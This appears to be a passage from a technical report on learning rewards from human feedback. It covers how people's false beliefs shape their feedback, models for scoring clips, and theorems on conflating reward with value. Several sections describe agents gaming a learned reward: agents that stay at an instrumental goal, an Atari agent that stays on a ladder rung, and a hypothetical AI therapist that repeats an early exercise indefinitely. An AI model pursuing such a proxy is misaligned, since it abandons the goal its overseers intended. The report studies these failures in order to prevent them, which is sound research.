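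### Was it really the belief?

The direct effects are harder to interpret. The text changed people's feedback in some way that their risk ratings didn't capture, and for ice this accounted for most of the change.

A participant who reads "BE CAREFUL!" may supply careful routes because she guesses the experimenter wants them, whatever she herself believes about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues anticipated this and wrote the texts to describe the environment, without telling participants to choose a longer or shorter path.

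Evidence from other experiments suggests that such compliance is usually too weak to explain the whole result. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses 0.21 standard deviations in the expected direction. Even if the two elf texts each shifted responses by that much in opposite directions, compliance would explain less than half of the total effect. The effects varied widely, though, and the meta-analysis predicts that a new study could find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations in the expected direction to one of 0.46 in the opposite direction. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) is more reassuring, concluding from work in experimental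 economics that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

The direct effect might also include the influence of beliefs that the ratings missed. A single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone thinks about a map full of holes. A person might give a 4 both before and after deciding that one particular corner is deadly. If so, the analysis attributes too little of the effect to beliefs.

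Confounding could have the opposite effect. The researchers randomised the text but could not randomise what people believed after reading it. Sharples and colleagues explain that random assignment prevents confounding between the treatment and the intermediate step, and between the treatment and the outcome, but not between the intermediate step and the outcome. In the heart trial, surgeons chose whose sac to remove, so those patients may have differed in ways that affected their recovery. In the elf trial, a nervous participant might rate slipping as likely and also plan long detours, without the belief causing the detours.

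The baseline measurements help with nervousness, since a nervous person was probably nervous before reading the text too. *Adjusting for Baseline Measurements of the Mediators and Outcome* calls this kind of adjustment a necessary first step against confounding, and Shaheen and colleagues adjusted for both the earlier risk ratings and the earlier routes. The adjustment helps less with attention. Someone who skims the text will change both her risk rating and her feedback very little. If the text also affects feedback in other ways, this makes the two look more closely linked than they are. Her behavior before seeing the text wouldn't necessarily show that she would skim it.

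The danger text may also have changed what people wanted, which is the most awkward possibility for reward learning. "BE CAREFUL!" might make a fall seem worse as well as more likely. The researchers told everyone to reach the cookie and avoid the cliffs, but they measured only how likely participants thought a slip was, not how much they minded a fall. If the text made them mind it more, it changed r_H along with T_H, and differences in their feedback could reflect both changes, which is a small version of the problem the trial investigates.

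People can also change how they turn the same objective into feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused such changes in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods used to train chatbots, among other systems.) In their driving game, a vehicle earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They showed some people calculations about each clip, trained others to judge clips by a particular rule, and in a third experiment changed only the wording of the question. Each method significantly shifted people's choices towards at least one of the rules, while the rewards for coins and goals stayed the same. A warning about slippery ground could similarly lead someone to judge a route by its most dangerous step instead of its average outcome.

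The exact split between direct and indirect effects is therefore uncertain, but the total effect doesn't depend on it. The researchers assigned the texts at random, the texts differed mainly in how they described the ground, and the feedback changed a great deal. A learner that assumes shared dynamics would have to attribute that change to reward or noise, whether or not the five-point ratings captured the whole belief.

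### From a planning game to a working agent

Shaheen and colleagues deliberately did not let participants see Elfie carry out a plan, because people who watched her slip or stay upright would revise their beliefs during the experiment and make the comparison less clear. But in many real systems people watch the agent, and a few safe crossings might be enough to correct a false belief about the ledge.

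The researchers reply that watching the agent won't always correct mistaken beliefs. A cautious user may stop the agent before it tries the path that would prove her wrong, so she never sees the evidence. They also cite research on risk perception that suggests people often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence, and they make a similar argument about systems in which a person and a robot adapt to each other over time. These replies are reasonable, but the trial didn't test them. It did find that feedback on ice was 0.168 standard deviations more cautious in the first game than in the third, so caution can evidently fade a little even when people haven't seen Elfie move.

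The sample was also narrow, with about 97% of participants affiliated with Arizona State University and an average age of 20. Two thirds came through university participant pools and received course credit. Random assignment still makes the comparison between texts fair within this group, so the narrow sample casts more doubt on how large the effect is in other groups than on whether it exists. Older people, or people who know the real machine well, might pay less attention to a few lines of text.

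Shaheen and colleagues call the manipulation, which included a warning in capital letters, "explicit and drastic". People's misunderstandings of robots rarely arise this way. The researchers expect the result to hold for subtler mistakes and in more complex settings such as driving, but leave testing this to future work. They also mention that planning may be harder in a dangerous world than in a safe one, which could affect feedback independently of belief.

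Nobody in the trial had a false belief about the ground, because Elfie never moved and there was no true slipperiness for either text to misstate. The trial shows that people's feedback depends on their beliefs. The researchers did not train a reward model on their data, so the conclusion that a false belief would corrupt a reward also relies on the earlier argument about what a learner does with such feedback. Gong and Zhang did learn rewards from feedback shaped by false beliefs in their 2020 coffee-robot study, which a later section covers.

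The trial also did not vary the objective. No group had seedlings to protect, so the results can't show how feedback from a mistaken participant compares with feedback from someone like the gardener. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that reward learners must explicitly model people's beliefs, but they did not compare a learner that does so with one that doesn't. Their evidence makes the problem credible but doesn't show that this is the best solution.

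### Doubting the robot instead of the ground

A person can also be wrong about the agent. Suppose a third observer knows the ledge is dry but thinks the robot is clumsy and will step off the side one time in ten. She values the robot's position on the ledge at −2, the same as the mistaken person in the first example. The value function depends on the policy as well as the dynamics, so a false belief about either can produce the same value.

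Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) build this into their model of the human in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their cliff example, whether to prefer the risky path depends on what the agent can do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe two older models that make the proposal easier to understand. The usual one, *partial return*, assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip. The *regret* model assumes they compare how far each clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, which means judging the future as if the agent will act perfectly from then on.

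Suppose people compare two clips that show only the first move, onto the ledge in one and along the detour in the other. Each move loses 1 point, so under partial return the clips tie and people pick the ledge half the time. Under the regret model, someone who knows the ledge is dry compares a future worth 8 on the ledge with one worth 4 on the detour, so at β = 0.5 she picks the ledge with probability 0.88. In the belief-based model, the person who thinks the robot is clumsy compares −3 with 4 and picks the ledge with probability 0.03. All three calculations use the same reward function and the same dry ledge.

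Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. They primed one group to think the agent capable and another to think it less so, then asked people for preferences about driving. (Gong and Zhang's driving study, discussed in a later section, is a separate experiment.) According to Shaheen and colleagues' summary, people's beliefs about the agent's abilities shaped the preferences they gave. The study covered only preferences, whereas the elf trial also tested corrections and interventions.

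Dandekar and colleagues also ask what a person *should* believe about the agent when giving feedback. Assuming a perfect agent, which is what the designer hopes to build, can teach the wrong behavior. If the robot is clumsy and training can't fix that, the ledge is worth −3 and the detour 4. Someone who judges as if the robot had perfect balance will teach it to take the ledge, and it will fall. In simulated grid worlds, assuming a perfect agent was often worse than having beliefs closer to what the agent could do. These experiments did train a policy on the feedback, but the people giving it were simulated.

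Their theory also limits the damage. Let δ be the largest mismatch, measured in value, between the person's beliefs about the agent and the ideal beliefs. Then the learned policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The denominator comes from summing the discounted losses over all future steps. If an error causes a loss of at most δ at each step, the total discounted loss is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). This limit is 10δ when γ = 0.9, as in the elf maps, and 100δ when γ = 0.99.

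Small mismatches therefore guarantee small losses, provided that the agent doesn't look too far ahead. A large mismatch may still do no harm if it leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The limit on the loss can also be far above the real loss. In the ledge example γ is 1, so the formula gives no limit, yet a robot that takes the detour because someone wrongly thinks it is clumsy loses only 4 points a trip.

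## How does an expected future get recorded as a reward?

In the first example, the mistaken person values the ledge tile at −2. She values the first tile of the detour at 5, since the goal is five moves away. If she compares clips of the robot's first move, she favours the detour by 7 points, although neither clip contains a fall or a goal and each move subtracts 1 point. A learner that models her choice using only what happened in the clips has to attribute the 7-point difference to the rewards of the two tiles where the robot ended up.

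Someone who knows that the ledge is dry causes the same problem. She values the ledge tile at 9 and the detour tile at 5, so the learner gives the ledge tile 4 extra points, though standing on it is worth nothing in itself. In both cases the learner records a forecast as a reward, though only one of the forecasts is wrong. Whether a learner can avoid this depends on its model of how people score a clip.

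### Three scores for a short clip

Write a clip as a sequence of states and actions that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$. Researchers have proposed three main scores for it:

| Score | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | Rewards inside the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \big[Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\big]$ | How far each action falls short of the best one |
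| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | Rewards inside the clip, plus what the person expects afterwards |

$Q_*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on, and $V_*(s)$ is the return from acting perfectly from state $s$ onward. The *advantage*, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret score from the driving-game studies is the negative sum of the advantages. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that score as a replacement for partial return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed the bootstrapped return, in which $V$ is the return the person expects, whether or not that expectation is correct.

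When each action has only one possible outcome, the intermediate state values in the cumulative advantage cancel, leaving the sum of the rewards in the clip plus $V_*(s_T)$ minus $V_*(s_0)$. Partial return therefore counts only the rewards in the clip, bootstrapped return adds the value of the last state, and cumulative advantage also subtracts the value of the first.

Knox and colleagues tested which of these terms matter to real people. They taught participants a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and pays for fuel on the way, then asked them to choose between pairs of three-move clips. After the researchers had removed people who misunderstood the game or ever preferred hitting a sheep, 50 of the 143 participants remained, with 1,812 choices. Partial return gave the typical choice a probability of about 54%, and regret gave it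 about 56%, where a coin toss would give 50%. (These figures convert the average losses of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.69 that the paper reports.)

The gap is small, and a more flexible model shows where it comes from. When Knox and colleagues fitted a weight for each term to the data, the weights were 1.0 for the reward inside the clip, 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first state. People therefore counted the expected future almost as heavily as the reward they could see. The weight on the first state is about halfway between 0, which bootstrapped return uses, and −1, which regret uses, so neither model fits exactly. In a separate test of how well each model recovers the reward, regret matched or beat a version of bootstrapped return. The data are good evidence that people look ahead. But the researchers calculated all the values from the true map, which the participants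 had studied, so the data are weak evidence about how people choose when they expect the wrong future.

### A grid that does not wrap around

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate a false belief with a robot that has to reach a treasure in a grid. The person thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, but there is actually a wall. A single row of seven cells is enough to show the consequences. The robot collects 10 points when it reaches the treasure in cell 7, and the trip ends there. It loses 1 point for every move, including a push against the wall, which leaves it where it was.

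| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Value to the person who believes in wrapping | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The robot starts in cell 2. In clip A it moves one cell left, and in clip B it moves two cells right. With the softmax model at a reliability of 1, the scores give these choices:

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
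|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, any beliefs | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | 0 | −3 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrapped return, mistaken beliefs | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | 3 | 5 | 0.12 |

Under partial return, everyone tends to prefer clip A just because it is shorter. The other two scores depend on beliefs, but they predict the same choice here because both clips start in cell 2, so the value of the first state cancels. These two scores lead to different results when a learner infers a reward from the choices.

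Suppose the person chooses by bootstrapped return, and the learner first collects her comparisons between one-move clips that start in the same cell. In cell 1, she prefers a push against the wall to a step back to cell 2, because the push leaves the robot in cell 1, which she values at 9, and she values cell 2 at 8.

A partial-return learner that gives each cell a reward can match these choices only if the rewards equal her values plus a constant. If the constant is zero, cell 1 gets 9, cell 2 gets 8 and so on. A robot then stands at the wall, because it can collect 9 points per step there but only 10 points once by taking the treasure.

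The cumulative-advantage learner takes her beliefs into account but assumes that they are true. If they are true, she knows about the wall, and her preference for pushing it means that pushing is the best action there. The simplest reward that fits gives 0 for a push, −1 for turning back from cell 1, and −2 and −1 for heading right from cells 2 and 3. Under this reward, a robot in cell 2 would lose 3 points by going to the treasure and none by going to the wall, so it also ends up at the wall.

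A bootstrapped learner fits two functions, r and V. It can't infer from those one-move comparisons how much of the value to assign to each, but it can from other clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot moving from cell 2 to cell 1, and another shows the same move followed by one push against the wall. Both end in cell 1, so the 9 points she expects from there cancel, and only the penalty for the push remains. She picks the clip with the push 27% of the time, which is the rate for an action that loses 1 point. The learner can find the reward for the treasure in the same way. It ends up with the right reward and a separate record that she expects 9 points from cell 1. Planning with that reward and the true dynamics, the robot turns right and earns 10 − 5 = 5 points.

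This works only if she scores the push by where the clip shows the robot ending up. If she scores it by where she expects a push to lead, which is to the treasure, then every move in both clips looks perfect to her and she picks each clip half the time. The learned reward then includes no penalty for pushing. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their method relies on clips showing outcomes as well as actions. Participants in the elf trial judged plans that nobody had carried out, so their feedback contained no outcomes for the method to use.

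Marklund and Van Roy also work out whether each learner would recover a suitable reward from unlimited data if people chose in each of the three ways:

| How the person chooses | Partial-return learner | Cumulative-advantage learner | Bootstrapped learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
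| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner handles the first row easily because partial return is the special case in which V is zero everywhere. The cumulative-advantage learner fails there because it treats a preference for a momentary gain as advice about what to do. Marklund and Van Roy's example has a good state, where staying carries a tiny penalty and leaving carries none, and a bad state with a penalty of 1 point per step. People who score only the clip favour leaving, so the learner sends the robot to the bad state. The third row is the important one for mistaken beliefs because the bootstrapped learner has no advantage there.

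### The Alignment Theorem

In the grid, the bootstrapped learner recovered the right reward from someone with a false belief. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this happens in general under two axioms that connect what a person wants in the long run with how she compares clips. A *lottery* here is a probability distribution over endless futures.

1. **Reward representation.** Some reward function r ranks all lotteries as she does. She prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected total reward is higher, in the limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1.
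2. **Alignment.** Some policy π and believed dynamics T_H describe how she imagines every clip continuing. She prefers clip h to clip h′ exactly when she prefers the lottery that starts with h and continues by π and T_H to the one that starts with h′ and continues in the same way.

By the *Alignment Theorem*, at least one pair (r, V) has bootstrapped returns that reproduce all her preferences between clips, and for any such pair, ranking lotteries over futures by r alone matches her own ranking. Neither axiom requires π or T_H to be accurate.

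The proof depends on keeping track of where her beliefs enter. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the future she imagines. An endless future can have an infinite total, so Marklund and Van Roy measure each reward relative to this average. The score of a clip and its imagined continuation is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\,\big] + V(s_T)$$

Her beliefs affect this score through V, which the learner fits separately, and through $\bar r$. Because $\bar r$ is the same at every step, subtracting it from the reward throughout every endless future doesn't change how those futures rank. The reward $r - \bar r$ therefore represents the same objective as r, whatever beliefs produced $\bar r$.

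That argument works only if $\bar r$ is the same wherever a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy guarantee this by requiring that, in the imagined future, the share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on the starting point. So the person must think that nothing in a clip has permanent effects. The condition fails if they believe that a fall would wreck the robot for good, while a safe crossing would leave it earning points for years.

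Axiom 2 also requires the person to imagine the future in the same way after every clip. This is hard to meet in the wall example. The clip that reveals the penalty for a push also shows a robot failing to pass through the wall, and a sensible viewer would start to doubt that the grid wraps around. Her V would then change from one comparison to the next. Marklund and Van Roy suggest, as later work, extending the model to people who are unsure of the dynamics and learn about them from the clips.

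The reward must also depend on states the learner records. In lecture notes on the same model, Van Roy points out that a person may represent the situation in her own way and attach rewards to that representation. A robot whose map has no entry for seedlings can't assign them a reward, whichever score it uses.

Finally, r and V have to be consistent, which rules out some people whose way of judging clips is harmless. Suppose state 1 gives 1 point per step, state 2 loses 1 point, and a person looks only at what is in the clip, so that V = 0. She prefers a clip that goes from state 1 to state 2, worth 1 point, to an empty clip that just shows state 1, worth 0. But the first clip is the second one followed by the worst thing that could have happened, so no imagined future can justify her preference. Marklund and Van Roy fix this by adding a fictitious third state with no reward, where she imagines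 everything goes when a clip ends. Her preferences then satisfy the axioms, and the learned reward is still correct for the two real states.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the person's preference between every pair of clips. To see how much data a learner would need in practice, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. From either person's choices the learner recovered the same reward function, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. That is 600 comparisons for each of the 25 cells, and these simulated people followed the model exactly. Learning slowed down considerably when the researchers multiplied the values by 2, 4 or 8, since a large expected future drowns out the rewards in a short clip. It sped up when both clips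 ended in the same state, where the expected future cancels. (A later section covers methods that infer beliefs and rewards together.)

### Mixing reward with value

Most reward learners still use partial return, so it matters how much damage a reward does when some value is mixed into it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds that the damage can be as bad as possible even when the person's expectations are perfectly accurate.

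They say that a proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

Here β is the *degree of conflation*, not the reliability of choices in the softmax model. The proxy is the value function $V_*$ at β = 1 and approaches the true reward as β approaches 0. $V_*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would earn from state s onwards, above its long-run average. c and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which make no difference to the best policy in a task that never ends.

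The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point. From there, a move takes it to the terminal goal, where it gains M points before returning to the common state. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but it can't stay at the terminal goal.

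Suppose M = 20, ε = 1/50, and the proxy matches the true reward except for the instrumental goal, which it scores at 1 instead of −1.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

An agent that keeps moving takes 50 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at each goal, so a full cycle lasts 52 steps. Its average rewards per step are

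$$\text{true: } \frac{-1+20}{52} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad \text{proxy: } \frac{1+20}{52} \approx 0.40$$

If the agent stays at the instrumental goal instead, it averages 1 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward. The proxy correctly ranks the terminal goal as the best state, with a score 20 times that of the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect those 20 points only once every 52 steps, while it can collect 1 point at every step by staying put. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and no policy could do worse on the true reward.

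If the value of the common state is set to zero, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.27 and the terminal goal 19.63. The two values are close because the instrumental goal is one step away from the terminal goal. Mixing about 10% of these values with 90% of the true reward, then rescaling, gives the proxy in the table. The agent's behavior changes at a lower degree of conflation, about 7%. Just below that, the agent still cycles and earns the maximum of 0.37, so a test at 6% would have shown nothing wrong. Just above it, the agent earns −1.

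The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it shrinks as the terminal goal becomes rarer and more valuable. Marklund and colleagues give the general result as Theorem 1. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy averages −1 on the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in the extended version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². When β is 10%, M must be above 900, which is much stricter than necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

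### What standard learning returns

Theorem 2 concerns where conflation comes from, and it generalises what happened to the partial-return learner in the grid. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, and the learner compares single transitions from the same state, one leading to state $s$ and the other to $s'$. The reward of the starting state cancels, so a person picks the first with a probability that depends only on $V(s) - V(s')$. The learner assumes that the probability depends on $\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal:

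$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, which is a degree of conflation of 1. More data can't reduce it, because the error is in the learner's assumption about how people choose. The proof doesn't require V to be accurate, so if a person has false beliefs, the learned reward is her mistaken value function plus a constant. This is how the false belief that a grid wraps around led to a learned reward for standing next to a wall.

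Theorem 3 combines the two results. In the three-state example, a learner that compares transitions in this way always produces an agent that averages −1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/50, that threshold is about 1.02, so even a terminal goal worth 2 points is enough. With M = 20, the learned reward is about 18.3 points per step for staying at the instrumental goal and averages 0.7 for cycling. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to give a blend of reward and value instead of pure value. By Theorem 1, a blend can be just as harmful, but only if it contains enough value for the given M and ε.

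These results seem to conflict with an earlier, more reassuring one. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret. The learner then uses an approximation of the optimal advantage as its reward. If the learner recovers the advantage exactly, this does no harm, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent maximizes its reward by taking the best action each time.

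Unlike a value, an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is already in. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1.37 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent rewarded by advantages moves on. An agent rewarded by values is rewarded again at every step for being near the terminal goal. Theorem 2 covers rewards that depend only on the state. If the reward could also depend on the action, and outcomes were certain, advantages would fit the same comparisons equally well, because those comparisons are only between actions taken in the same state.

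But advantages are safe to use as rewards only when the learner gets them nearly right. If it overestimated the advantage of staying by 1.5 points, staying would score 0.13 per step and the agent would stay for ever. Knox and colleagues found this sensitivity in simulated grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took whichever action it scored highest. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the task should end and whether the agent could gain reward by repeating a loop. An agent puts off finishing when a loop gains reward, and if every loop loses reward, it finishes even when it shouldn't.

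### Where conflation is dangerous

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

The first property limits the reward an agent can get by doing the task as intended. The second lets it get reward in another way. The ledge map has both properties if the robot is allowed to stand still. The robot can reach the goal only once per trip, while the ledge tile loses it 1 point per step but has a value of 9 to anyone who knows the tile is dry. A robot that treated those values as rewards would stop on the ledge, one move from the goal, even though its feedback came from someone with no false beliefs.

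Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same result in many other environments with these two properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V.

Marklund and colleagues' evidence from a trained agent comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from people, and the agent playing this game climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the idea that people had approved of progress and the learner had recorded it as reward. However, nobody measured the degree of conflation,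 and not every failure in those experiments had this cause. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window, sometimes jumping and missing. Marklund and colleagues attribute the pacing to the same mechanism, but they attribute the missed jumps to a different fault, a learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from choices between transcripts of their sessions would probably favour those first short successes, which a cured patient would stop providing. The system could then earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Its developers would presumably notice and add a rule against that, but the next intermediate step in the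 treatment could cause the same problem.

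## Can a learner tell what people want from what they believe?

A learner could avoid storing a person's expectations as rewards by inferring her beliefs along with her objective, but both are hidden, and it would have to infer them from one record of behavior. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk, when she may have wanted a drink and been wrong about the hours. The bootstrapped learner could ignore people's beliefs because they compared clips that showed outcomes, but a record of where someone walked contains no such comparisons.

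### Four explanations for one detour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot tell what a person wants from what she believes by observing her behavior alone. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner covers everything else that affects her decisions, including how well she reasons, how far ahead she looks and her false beliefs. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

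Suppose we see someone choose the detour every time. With the point values from the first example, at least four pairs are compatible with that:

| Planner | Reward | What a robot would do with that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route, knows that the ledge is dry | The gardener's | Take the detour |
| Picks the best route, thinks that the ledge is slippery | The designer's | Take the ledge |
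| Picks the detour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Picks the worst route, knows that the ledge is dry | The gardener's with every sign reversed | Take the ledge and earn 11 points for crushing the seedlings |

In the last row the ledge is worth 3 and the detour −4, so someone who always picks the worst route takes the detour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The third row contains the full proof. A planner that ignores its input is compatible with any reward, so we could replace the zeros with any other values. Watching the person on more maps doesn't help, because such a planner can list what she does on each one. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the learner perfect knowledge of her policy in every state, and the theorem still holds.

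A robot that guesses the wrong reward can lose a lot. The detour scores 7 points more than the ledge under the gardener's reward and 7 points less under the reversed reward, so a robot that commits to either route loses 7 points if it has picked the wrong reward. If it tosses a coin, it loses 3.5 points on average under either reward, which is half of the worst case. No strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: whatever a robot does, there is some reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

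### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann also show, more surprisingly, that preferring simple explanations favors the pairs in the bottom half of the table. Those pairs look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations in order to avoid contrived ones. The paper measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

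Any program that produces a compatible pair can be made to produce the person's policy by adding one short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding "do this whatever the reward is, and set the reward to zero" to the shortest program for the policy produces the pair in the third row, which is therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A similar addition produces a pair in which the person looks only one step ahead and gets a point for each thing she actually does. Under this pair, all her behavior is perfectly rational, including behavior that people would call a mistake.

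Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments, that a sensible pair of planner and reward probably needs a longer program because it has to separate a person's mistakes from what she wants. In one experiment they describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to include that effect and its exact size, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could devise a language in which the sensible pair is one symbol long.

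The argument for the reversed pair doesn't depend on a conjecture. Negating both the true planner and the true reward, whatever they are, produces the same behavior and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A preference for short programs might favor the original pair by a few symbols, but further observation can't widen that gap because both pairs predict the same behavior.

Data alone cannot show which explanation of people's behavior is right, so a learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind.

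### What fixing the planner achieves

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, reply that the theorem doesn't apply directly to false beliefs. Their argument splits the planner in two. In this report's symbols,

$$\text{feedback} = C(r_H,\, T_H)$$

where C is the computation that turns a reward and a set of believed dynamics into feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner combines C with T_H. According to Gong and Zhang, the impossibility comes from the freedom to choose C, since a suitable C can map any reward to the observed feedback. If the learner takes C as given, for instance as softmax choice, each combination of reward and belief predicts particular feedback, and the data can rule some combinations out.

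They are right about how the proof works. A softmax planner with a zero reward would choose at random, which rules out the third row of the table. A softmax planner also never prefers the worst route, which rules out the fourth. But the gardener and the mistaken person, the two people this problem is about, both remain possible.

Fixing the planner doesn't even rule out opposite rewards. Imagine a saboteur who wants the reverse of what the designer wants, with 1 point for every move, −10 for reaching the goal and 100 for a fall. He knows that the ledge is dry but thinks that the robot would fall on the last move of the detour 3 times in 110. To him the ledge is worth 2 − 10 = −8, and the detour is worth

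$$6 + \tfrac{107}{110}(-10) + \tfrac{3}{110}(100) = -1$$

The difference is −7, the same as for the mistaken person, so under the same softmax rule with β = 0.5, both choose the ledge 3% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. These two rewards are opposites, yet in both cases she makes the best choice given what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could tell which reward she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, because her belief would then not be in doubt.

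With a known planner and an unrestricted reward, a single environment may not rule out any belief. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under the entropy-regularised form of softmax choice, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has some reward that explains it. This holds for any dynamics, so a learner can choose any T_H and then find a reward that explains the observed policy.

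Gong and Zhang concede that reward learning never has a unique solution, and that learning the dynamics as well "only aggravates the issue". The only remedies they know of are assumptions built into the priors or into the way a method measures error.

### How GeReL infers both

GeReL (Generalized Reward Learning with biased beliefs about domain dynamics) is a method that uses a person's ratings to estimate her reward and her believed dynamics together. A robot that knows the true dynamics carries out randomly generated trips, and the person rates each one.

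It assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of features that the designer has listed, such as whether the robot is wet:

$$r_H(s) = w_0\phi_0(s) + w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots$$

The weights have a Gaussian prior. For each state and action, the person's belief about what happens next is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. These lists have a *Dirichlet* prior, a standard probability distribution over such lists.

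GeReL also needs a rule that turns wants and beliefs into a rating. It first works out π_H, the softmax policy that the person would expect given a candidate reward and candidate beliefs. The predicted rating of a trip with n actions is then

$$\text{rating} = \text{maximum} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_H(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

plus some Gaussian noise. The power 1/n stops long trips from scoring badly just for being long. Suppose that the maximum is 5 and the mistaken person expects the robot to step onto the ledge 3% of the time, with no choices after that. She rates a ledge trip at 5 × √0.03, or about 0.9, and a detour at almost 5.

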